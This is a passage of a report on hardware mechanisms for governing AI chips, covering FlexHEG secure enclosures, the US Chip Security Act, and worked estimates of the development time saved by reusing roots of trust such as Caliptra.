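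Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to break a rule without being caught, from overt adversaries, who don't mind being caught, for example because they have decided to leave an agreement. Tamper-evident seals, cameras and inspections may be enough to deter a covert adversary, particularly one who would have to tamper with thousands of chips. Stopping an overt adversary requires an enclosure that detects the intrusion and disables the accelerator before the adversary can remove the controls.

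A surge of voltage from charged capacitors could disable the chip, as could triggering thousands of antifuses, tiny circuit elements that permanently change the chip. Capacitors could be added to existing designs, but antifuses have to be part of the accelerator from the start. An enclosure also has to let heat out, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200, and repairs become difficult if nobody may open it.

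Small security processors in tamper-responsive enclosures are already on sale. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest physical rating under the FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The important unknown is how much work it would take to break each chip. If each attack took weeks of expert work, a state might extract keys from a few chips but couldn't do so for a whole data center.

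The owner also needs protection, because a state that accepts checks on its chips will worry that a foreign manufacturer has hidden a way to spy on them or switch them off. Open source code helps the state inspect the rules, but it would also need some assurance that the silicon matches the code. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each side scan randomly chosen chips, or that an accelerator contain checking processors from several manufacturers and compare their outputs. Either measure goes well beyond what Caliptra or OpenTitan requires of integrators today.

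### How long the proposers expect it to take

The two 2025 reports by Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues belong to a three-part series commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA. The reports propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which combine a checking processor with a secure enclosure. The overview says only that development could take several years, but Petrie and Aarne's technical report gives figures.

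| Work | Estimate | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Add changes to all leading accelerator designs | 1–4 years | Rough estimate, and unnamed sources that give three years for a major redesign |
| Replace older chips in frontier AI development | 2.7–3.9 years | Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips |
| Both steps together | 3.7–7.9 years | Sum of the two |
| Deploy through firmware or added parts, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | None |
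| Design an open-source checking processor | 10–40 person-years | None |
| Adapt existing tamper-evident methods | 2–10 person-years | None |

Only the replacement time is based on data, and it could change if companies buy new chips more slowly. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned for the second half of the decade. But they estimated that a manufacturer that started work in April 2025, when they published, would not displace older chips before about the end of 2028.

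Petrie and Aarne's estimate for the processor is the closest to this report's subject, and they name OpenTitan as a possible foundation for the processor. OpenTitan already has many of the features on their list, such as secure boot and lockstep processors, but they don't specify how much of this work their estimate assumes the designers could reuse. The estimate also doesn't separate design from manufacture and testing, and person-years can't be converted into a delivery date without a team size.

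Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks add up to between 52 and 92 person-years, not including integration, and some of the items are open-ended. Their suggested budget for the whole effort is $10 million to $100 million.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that simpler measures, such as inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, could make FlexHEG unnecessary if the states involved trusted each other enough. They also point out that a chip can't detect whether someone is searching for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them, a limit that more secure hardware wouldn't remove.

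### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

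The act was still pending when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) appeared on 3 December 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, though this act might not be among them.

The Chip Security Act doesn't appear to make location tracking compulsory, though news reports disagree. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, under which periodic on-site audits also count as a "chip security mechanism". ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as a requirement, but it relies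 on a release from a House committee that supports the bill. The quoted text is better evidence, though the Senate's wording may differ.

Under the March text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. If the act became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027. The department would also have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorized movements, and it could waive some requirements that harmed US competitiveness.

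The wording favors inspections and firmware for existing chips over a new root of trust, because a new root of trust wouldn't be feasible on the day of enactment. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could move chips in or out beforehand, and argues for inspections at random or on very short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia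 didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs some caution.

Both statements could be true. A timed reply needs little more than a protected key, a signature and some firmware, so Nvidia could probably offer one for chips that their owners leave intact. Nobody has shown that it would work against a state that opens the chips. A version that works only on intact chips would be enough for the act's supporters if their main target is smugglers who resell chips.

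Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a different argument against restrictions. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, he told Congress under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that shutting Nvidia out of the country gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected market. This is an objection to limits on sales rather than to location checks themselves, which might even make a government more willing to allow exports to other countries. But buyers might prefer a Huawei chip if they feared that the US government could track or disable an American one.

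FlexHEG's designers try to address that fear in three ways. Several parties would have to approve a change to the rules, the tamper response would be separate from the checking processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and an owner could use a version that only verifies claims and never blocks the chip. The parts of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes require none of these safeguards. A buyer outside the United States would have to trust Nvidia and the Commerce Department, or rely on whatever the manufacturer chose to publish.

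## How much development time reuse could save

Petrie and Aarne estimated that an open-source checking processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, but they didn't estimate how much sooner a chip could ship if its designers reused an existing root of trust. That would require comparing schedules for the whole chip with and without reuse. Suppose Caliptra spares a design team 15 months of work on a root of trust. If the host's processors and memory interfaces wouldn't be ready before the team could have finished its own root of trust, reuse saves labor but the chip still ships on the same day.

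### The calculation

Some stages of a project can run side by side, while others have to wait for an earlier stage to finish. The longest chain of stages that depend on one another is the critical path, and it sets the earliest possible finish. The expected time until a feature ships is:

`T = L + p × r`

L is the length of the critical path in months, which is the sum of the stages on it. The probability that the feature causes an extra tapeout is p, and r is the delay in months that such a tapeout would add. The time saved, S, is the difference between designing a new root of trust and reusing an existing one:

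`S = (L_new − L_reuse) + (p_new − p_reuse) × r`

For a block inside a larger chip, work on the block and work on the rest of the host run side by side until RTL freeze. The critical path is then:

`L = max(H, B) + F`

H is the number of months until the rest of the host is ready to freeze, B is the number of months until the root of trust is ready, and F is the time from freeze to shipment. F is about the same whichever root of trust the company uses, so it cancels out of the saving.

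Suppose a new root of trust takes 24 months and Caliptra takes nine. Ignoring respins, a host that is otherwise ready in 12 months could freeze at month 12 instead of month 24, which saves 12 months. The saving falls to six months if the host needs 18 months, and to zero if it needs 24 or more, because a new root of trust would be ready by then anyway.

This assumes that the company delays the host until its root of trust is ready. But a company is unlikely to hold back a valuable accelerator for long. It would more likely ship the chip without the new block and add the block to the next generation. If generations freeze C months apart, the possible freeze dates are H, H + C, H + 2C and so on, and the block goes in at the first date by which it is ready.

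If the host chip freezes in 12 months and the next chip freezes 18 months later (H = 12, C = 18), the new design that takes 24 months has to wait for the freeze at month 30. The design that reuses Caliptra is ready for the freeze at month 12, so reuse saves 18 months instead of 12. But if the host freezes in eight months, the Caliptra design misses that freeze by one month. Both designs then go into the chip that freezes at month 26, and reuse saves no time even though it took 15 months less work.

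### What chip companies report about their schedules

The interval between chip generations determines how long a missed freeze delays a feature. Meta (2026) puts the industry's usual interval for AI chips at one to two years. The technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, gives 12 to 18 months for Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies.

Developing one chip takes longer than that, because companies work on several generations at once. Meta says hardware often reaches production two years after engineers design it around a projected workload. An interviewee on SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, gave two to three years from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to production, or three to four and a half years in total. The interviewee was promoting a new chip design method, so they had some reason to make the existing one look slow.

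At the fast end, OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to take Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models, from initial design to tapeout, according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Caliptra's developers took 16 to 18 months to develop Caliptra 1.0, so a team working at their pace could not design a root of trust of that scale from scratch in nine months. A ready-made block is therefore more valuable when the host chip's schedule is shorter, as long as engineers can integrate it in time.

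#### Late projects and respins

The best-known figures on respins come from the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which Siemens EDA commissioned from Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *Industry Data and Surveys* calls the survey "vendor-independent", but the company sells verification software and benefits if customers think verification is getting harder. Of the study's 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs.

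In Siemens EDA's survey, 5% of the custom-chip participants (16 people, if all 320 answered the question) reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. This doesn't mean that 95% of first chips failed, because the survey presumably counts planned tapeouts too. Earl Grey, for example, wouldn't qualify as a first-silicon success because it had engineering samples before its production version.

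The long-term decline is also less certain than it looks because the survey changed how it recruited participants. First-silicon success was between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018, according to Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Until 2022, the survey recruited people from industry lists, including members of Siemens EDA's training site, but in 2024 it switched to a company that supplies screened participants. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after the switch as exactly comparable. The fall from 14.4% to 5% happened after the switch, so it is better evidence of a real decline, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers.

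In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, who leads the study, writes that logic errors remain a major contributor to respins, but that participants also report problems with firmware, security, power and timing. According to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta are all such companies.

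Most projects also run late. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster says 75% were late in the 2024 edition, compared with about two-thirds historically. Siemens EDA again reported in 2026 that most projects were behind schedule. When the host is late, the root of trust has more time and reuse saves less, but a root of trust that is itself late may miss the freeze.

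The calculation depends on the time from tapeout to first samples and the length of a respin, but neither has a good public figure for AI accelerators. The closest figure is Earl Grey's eight months from RTL freeze to validated samples, which also includes layout. A respin can be faster if it changes only the wiring, because the factory can keep partly finished wafers in stock and add new wiring to them. Changing the transistors requires starting again with fresh wafers.

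### Three worked examples

The inputs below, and the savings calculated from them, are this report's own estimates. They aren't measurements.

| Input | Range in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New root of trust, ready to freeze | 18–36 | Caliptra 1.0 took 16–18 months from announcement, Earl Grey 43 |
| Caliptra, ready to freeze in the host | 6–12 | Judgment from the list of integration tasks |
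| Freeze to shipment | 12–24 | Judgment, informed by Earl Grey and the SemiWiki interview |
| Interval between generations | 12–24 | Meta's figure for the industry |
| Delay from one respin | 4–9 | Judgment, informed by Earl Grey's first samples |

The range for integrating Caliptra is the weakest of these, because integrators haven't published how long it took them.

#### A shipped chip that needs only firmware

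Suppose an accelerator already in data centers has a root of trust with a protected key, and a regulator wants it to answer timed location checks. Writing and testing the firmware might take three to six months. An outside review and fixes might take another two or three months, about as long as NCC Group's review of Caliptra took, including the retest. Signing and installing the update might take one to three more. The total would be six to 12 months, with no risk of a respin.

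If the accelerator had no suitable root of trust, the feature would have to wait for a new chip. In the fastest case, the next chip's design freezes in nine months and the chip ships 12 months after that. Nine months is just enough time to add Caliptra. In the slowest case, the design freezes in 24 months and the chip ships 24 months after that. Engineers can write the firmware while they wait for the silicon, so it adds no delay.

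| | Low saving | High saving |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a new chip | 21 months | 48 months |
| Update existing chips | 12 months | 6 months |
| **Time saved** | **9 months** | **42 months** |

These figures cover only the time until the first chips have the feature. A firmware update can also reach chips that companies already own, whereas a new chip design spreads only as companies buy new chips to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this replacement takes 2.7 to 3.9 years for frontier AI development. The saving would therefore be years larger if a rule had to cover most chips in use.

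However, the saving comes from having put a root of trust in the chip years earlier, and a proprietary one with the right functions would save as much time. Nobody has publicly confirmed volume shipments of an AI accelerator with Caliptra or Darjeeling, so for today's accelerators this example mostly concerns proprietary designs. The example also doesn't apply if the feature needs a circuit that the chip lacks, such as one that can stop an accelerator mid-computation.

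#### A chip that adds Caliptra before RTL freeze

A company that needs a root of trust for an accelerator it is designing can design its own or integrate Caliptra. The table uses an interval of 18 months between generations and excludes respins.

| Host ready to freeze | New design ready | Caliptra ready | Saved if the host waits | Saved if the host doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 12 | 0 months | 0 months |
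| Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 9 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Month 12 | Month 36 | Month 9 | 24 months | 36 months |
| Month 8 | Month 24 | Month 9 | 15 months | 0 months |

The low value is therefore zero. The high value is 24 months if the host waits. If it doesn't, the high value is 36 months, because a design that takes 36 months would miss two freezes.

When the host design freezes in eight months, Caliptra saves 15 months only if the company will accept a one-month delay. Otherwise, it saves no time, and the company ships a generation of accelerators without it. A company in this position could gain more by starting the integration a month earlier than from any improvement to Caliptra itself.

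The high values apply only to a company that would otherwise start from nothing. A company that already has a working root of trust could reuse it in its next chip with little extra work, so switching to Caliptra might save no time or even take longer, although customers might still want the common format and open code. A company could also license a commercial security block and avoid most of the design time, though it would still have to integrate the block. Caliptra's founders had reasons other than speed for adopting it, so their decision doesn't show that they expected to save time.

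#### A feature that also needs metering or limiting hardware

Metering needs circuits that neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra contains. Engineers can design these alongside the root of trust but then have to test the two together. The time until the whole feature is ready to freeze becomes:

`B = max(R, M) + J`

R is the time for the root of trust, M is the time to design and verify the metering hardware, and J is the time for joint testing. The table uses one year for a simple circuit and three years for a difficult one, both within the range that Petrie and Aarne give for changing leading accelerators. It assumes that the rest of the host is ready at month 12 and is held until the feature is ready.

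| | Low saving | High saving |
|---|---|---|
| New root of trust | 24 months | 36 months |
| Caliptra | 9 months | 9 months |
| Metering hardware | 36 months | 12 months |
| Joint testing | 6 months | 3 months |
| Feature ready with new root of trust | Month 42 | Month 39 |
| Feature ready with Caliptra | Month 42 | Month 15 |
| **Time saved** | **0 months** | **24 months** |

If the host doesn't wait and generations freeze every 18 months, the high value falls to 18 months. The version with Caliptra misses the freeze at month 12 and goes into the one at month 30, while the version with a new root of trust goes into the one at month 48.

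The high value applies only if the root of trust is slow to develop and the metering hardware is simple, perhaps a circuit that reads existing counters and halts the accelerator when they reach a limit. The interlock that Petrie and Aarne describe is much harder to build, so the low value is more realistic in that case. Reusing Caliptra would still free some engineers to work on the metering hardware, but adding people to a design project doesn't shorten it in proportion, especially if they have no experience with high-speed networking.

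### Changing the respin probability

The next table shows only the respin part of the saving, `(p_new − p_reuse) × r`.

| Chance of an extra tapeout with a new design | Chance with Caliptra | Delay from one respin | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 70% | 0% | 9 months | 6.3 months |
| 95% | 0% | 9 months | 8.6 months |
| 95% | 95% | 9 months | 0 months |
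| 10% | 30% | 6 months | −1.2 months |

The 70% and 95% figures are the shares of projects that needed more than one tapeout, given first-silicon success rates of 30% historically and 5% in 2026. Assuming the root of trust caused every extra tapeout is unrealistic, but it sets an upper limit of about nine months for a single respin. A project that needed several respins could lose more time.

If both designs have a 95% chance of an extra tapeout, the saving is zero. The falling rate of first-silicon success delays chips, but doesn't make reuse more valuable unless the reused block prevents some of the extra tapeouts. If nearly every chip needs another tapeout anyway, engineers can often fix a fault in the root of trust in that same tapeout without further delay. The probability in the formula should include only tapeouts that the company wouldn't otherwise have needed.

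In an older edition of the survey, described by SemiWiki, design errors were the most common root cause of faults, at about 70%, followed by incorrect or incomplete specifications, at about 50%. These add up to more than 100% because a project can have more than one cause. Reusing Caliptra's tested RTL should reduce design errors inside the block, but it can't correct a mistaken specification for the host. Reuse might even raise the risk if an integrator connects Caliptra wrongly, as in the last row of the table.

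An expected saving of 1.2 months can also mislead a planner, because a chip either avoids a respin or loses about six months to it. A regulator that sets a deadline has to allow for that delay.

### Changing the amount of new verification

How much verification an integrator has to repeat can matter more. Participants in the 2026 survey reported that verification takes an average of 49% of the time in a custom-chip project. For a new root of trust that takes 24 months, that would be about 12 months of verification. This is only a rough estimate, because verification overlaps with design and the survey covers whole chips.

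I assume that integrating Caliptra takes six months plus whatever share of those 12 months the integrator has to repeat. I also assume that the host chip's design is ready to freeze at month 12 and that the next generation's design freezes at month 30.

| Share of verification repeated | Caliptra ready | Saved if the host waits | Saved if the host doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Month 6 | 12 months | 18 months |
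| 25% | Month 9 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 50% | Month 12 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 75% | Month 15 | 9 months | 0 months |
| 100% | Month 18 | 6 months | 0 months |

Up to 50% additional verification doesn't change the saving, because the rest of the host is still not ready. Beyond that point, the whole saving is lost if the host can't be delayed, so a small increase in the work required can eliminate it. For a company deciding whether to modify Caliptra, the number of spare months before the freeze therefore matters more than the average saving.

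Metering reduces the saving more gradually if the host waits. If a new root of trust takes 24 months and Caliptra takes nine, metering hardware that takes 12 months leaves a saving of 12 months. The saving falls to six months if metering takes 18, and to zero if it takes 24 or more.

It's hard to predict what share of the testing an integrator would have to repeat. The core's own tests should mostly carry over if the integrator leaves the code alone, but its connections to the host are new in each chip and need new tests. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that a finished product can fail where separately tested parts meet, even when each part is correct and meets its coverage targets. If the hardest faults increasingly occur there, a pre-validated block saves a shrinking share of the total work. Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in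 this argument because it sells tools for testing whole systems, but several of Caliptra's known risks, such as unprotected host memory, fit the argument well.

AI tools could make these estimates out of date. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their work. If better tools cut the time to develop a new root of trust from 24 months to 12, and the time to integrate Caliptra from nine months to six, the saving for a host that freezes at month 12 would fall from 12 months to zero, because the new design would also be ready by then. If the same tools also brought the host's freeze forward to month six, reuse would save six months.

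### Has anyone measured the saving?

Meta comes closest to claiming a measured benefit. It says that building on modular, reusable designs lets it release a new accelerator every six months or less, instead of every one to two years. Its new chips also fit into existing racks, which shortens the time to production.

But the six months are the interval between Meta's releases, not the time it takes to develop a chip, and Meta could shorten that interval by running more projects at once. Meta also concentrates on chips for running AI models and builds on industry standards to make its chips easy to adopt. Any of these choices could explain part of the difference. Meta's planned chip with Rivos technology has slipped to 2027 or 2028, so the company's fast schedule evidently doesn't extend to every design.

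It is also hard to tell what explains Jalapeño's nine-month development time. Futurum mentions AI-assisted design and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and says the chip was designed from scratch around the needs of language models. Broadcom presumably reused some of its existing circuits, but nobody has published an estimate of how long the chip would have taken without them.

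Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra seems to offer a controlled comparison of development time with and without reuse. A convincing comparison would need equally experienced teams to build two similar host chips, one with a reused root of trust and the other with a new one, and companies have no commercial reason to pay for that. Darjeeling followed Earl Grey with some of the same partners, but in a different kind of chip. Peppermint's one-year schedule for design and verification is still a plan.

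An integrator could more easily provide evidence that is almost as useful by publishing the dates when it received Caliptra's RTL, when the block was ready to freeze, and when the rest of the host was ready. These dates would show whether the root of trust was on the critical path, and they would replace the weakest estimate in the examples above. No company that has announced a product with Caliptra appears to have published them.
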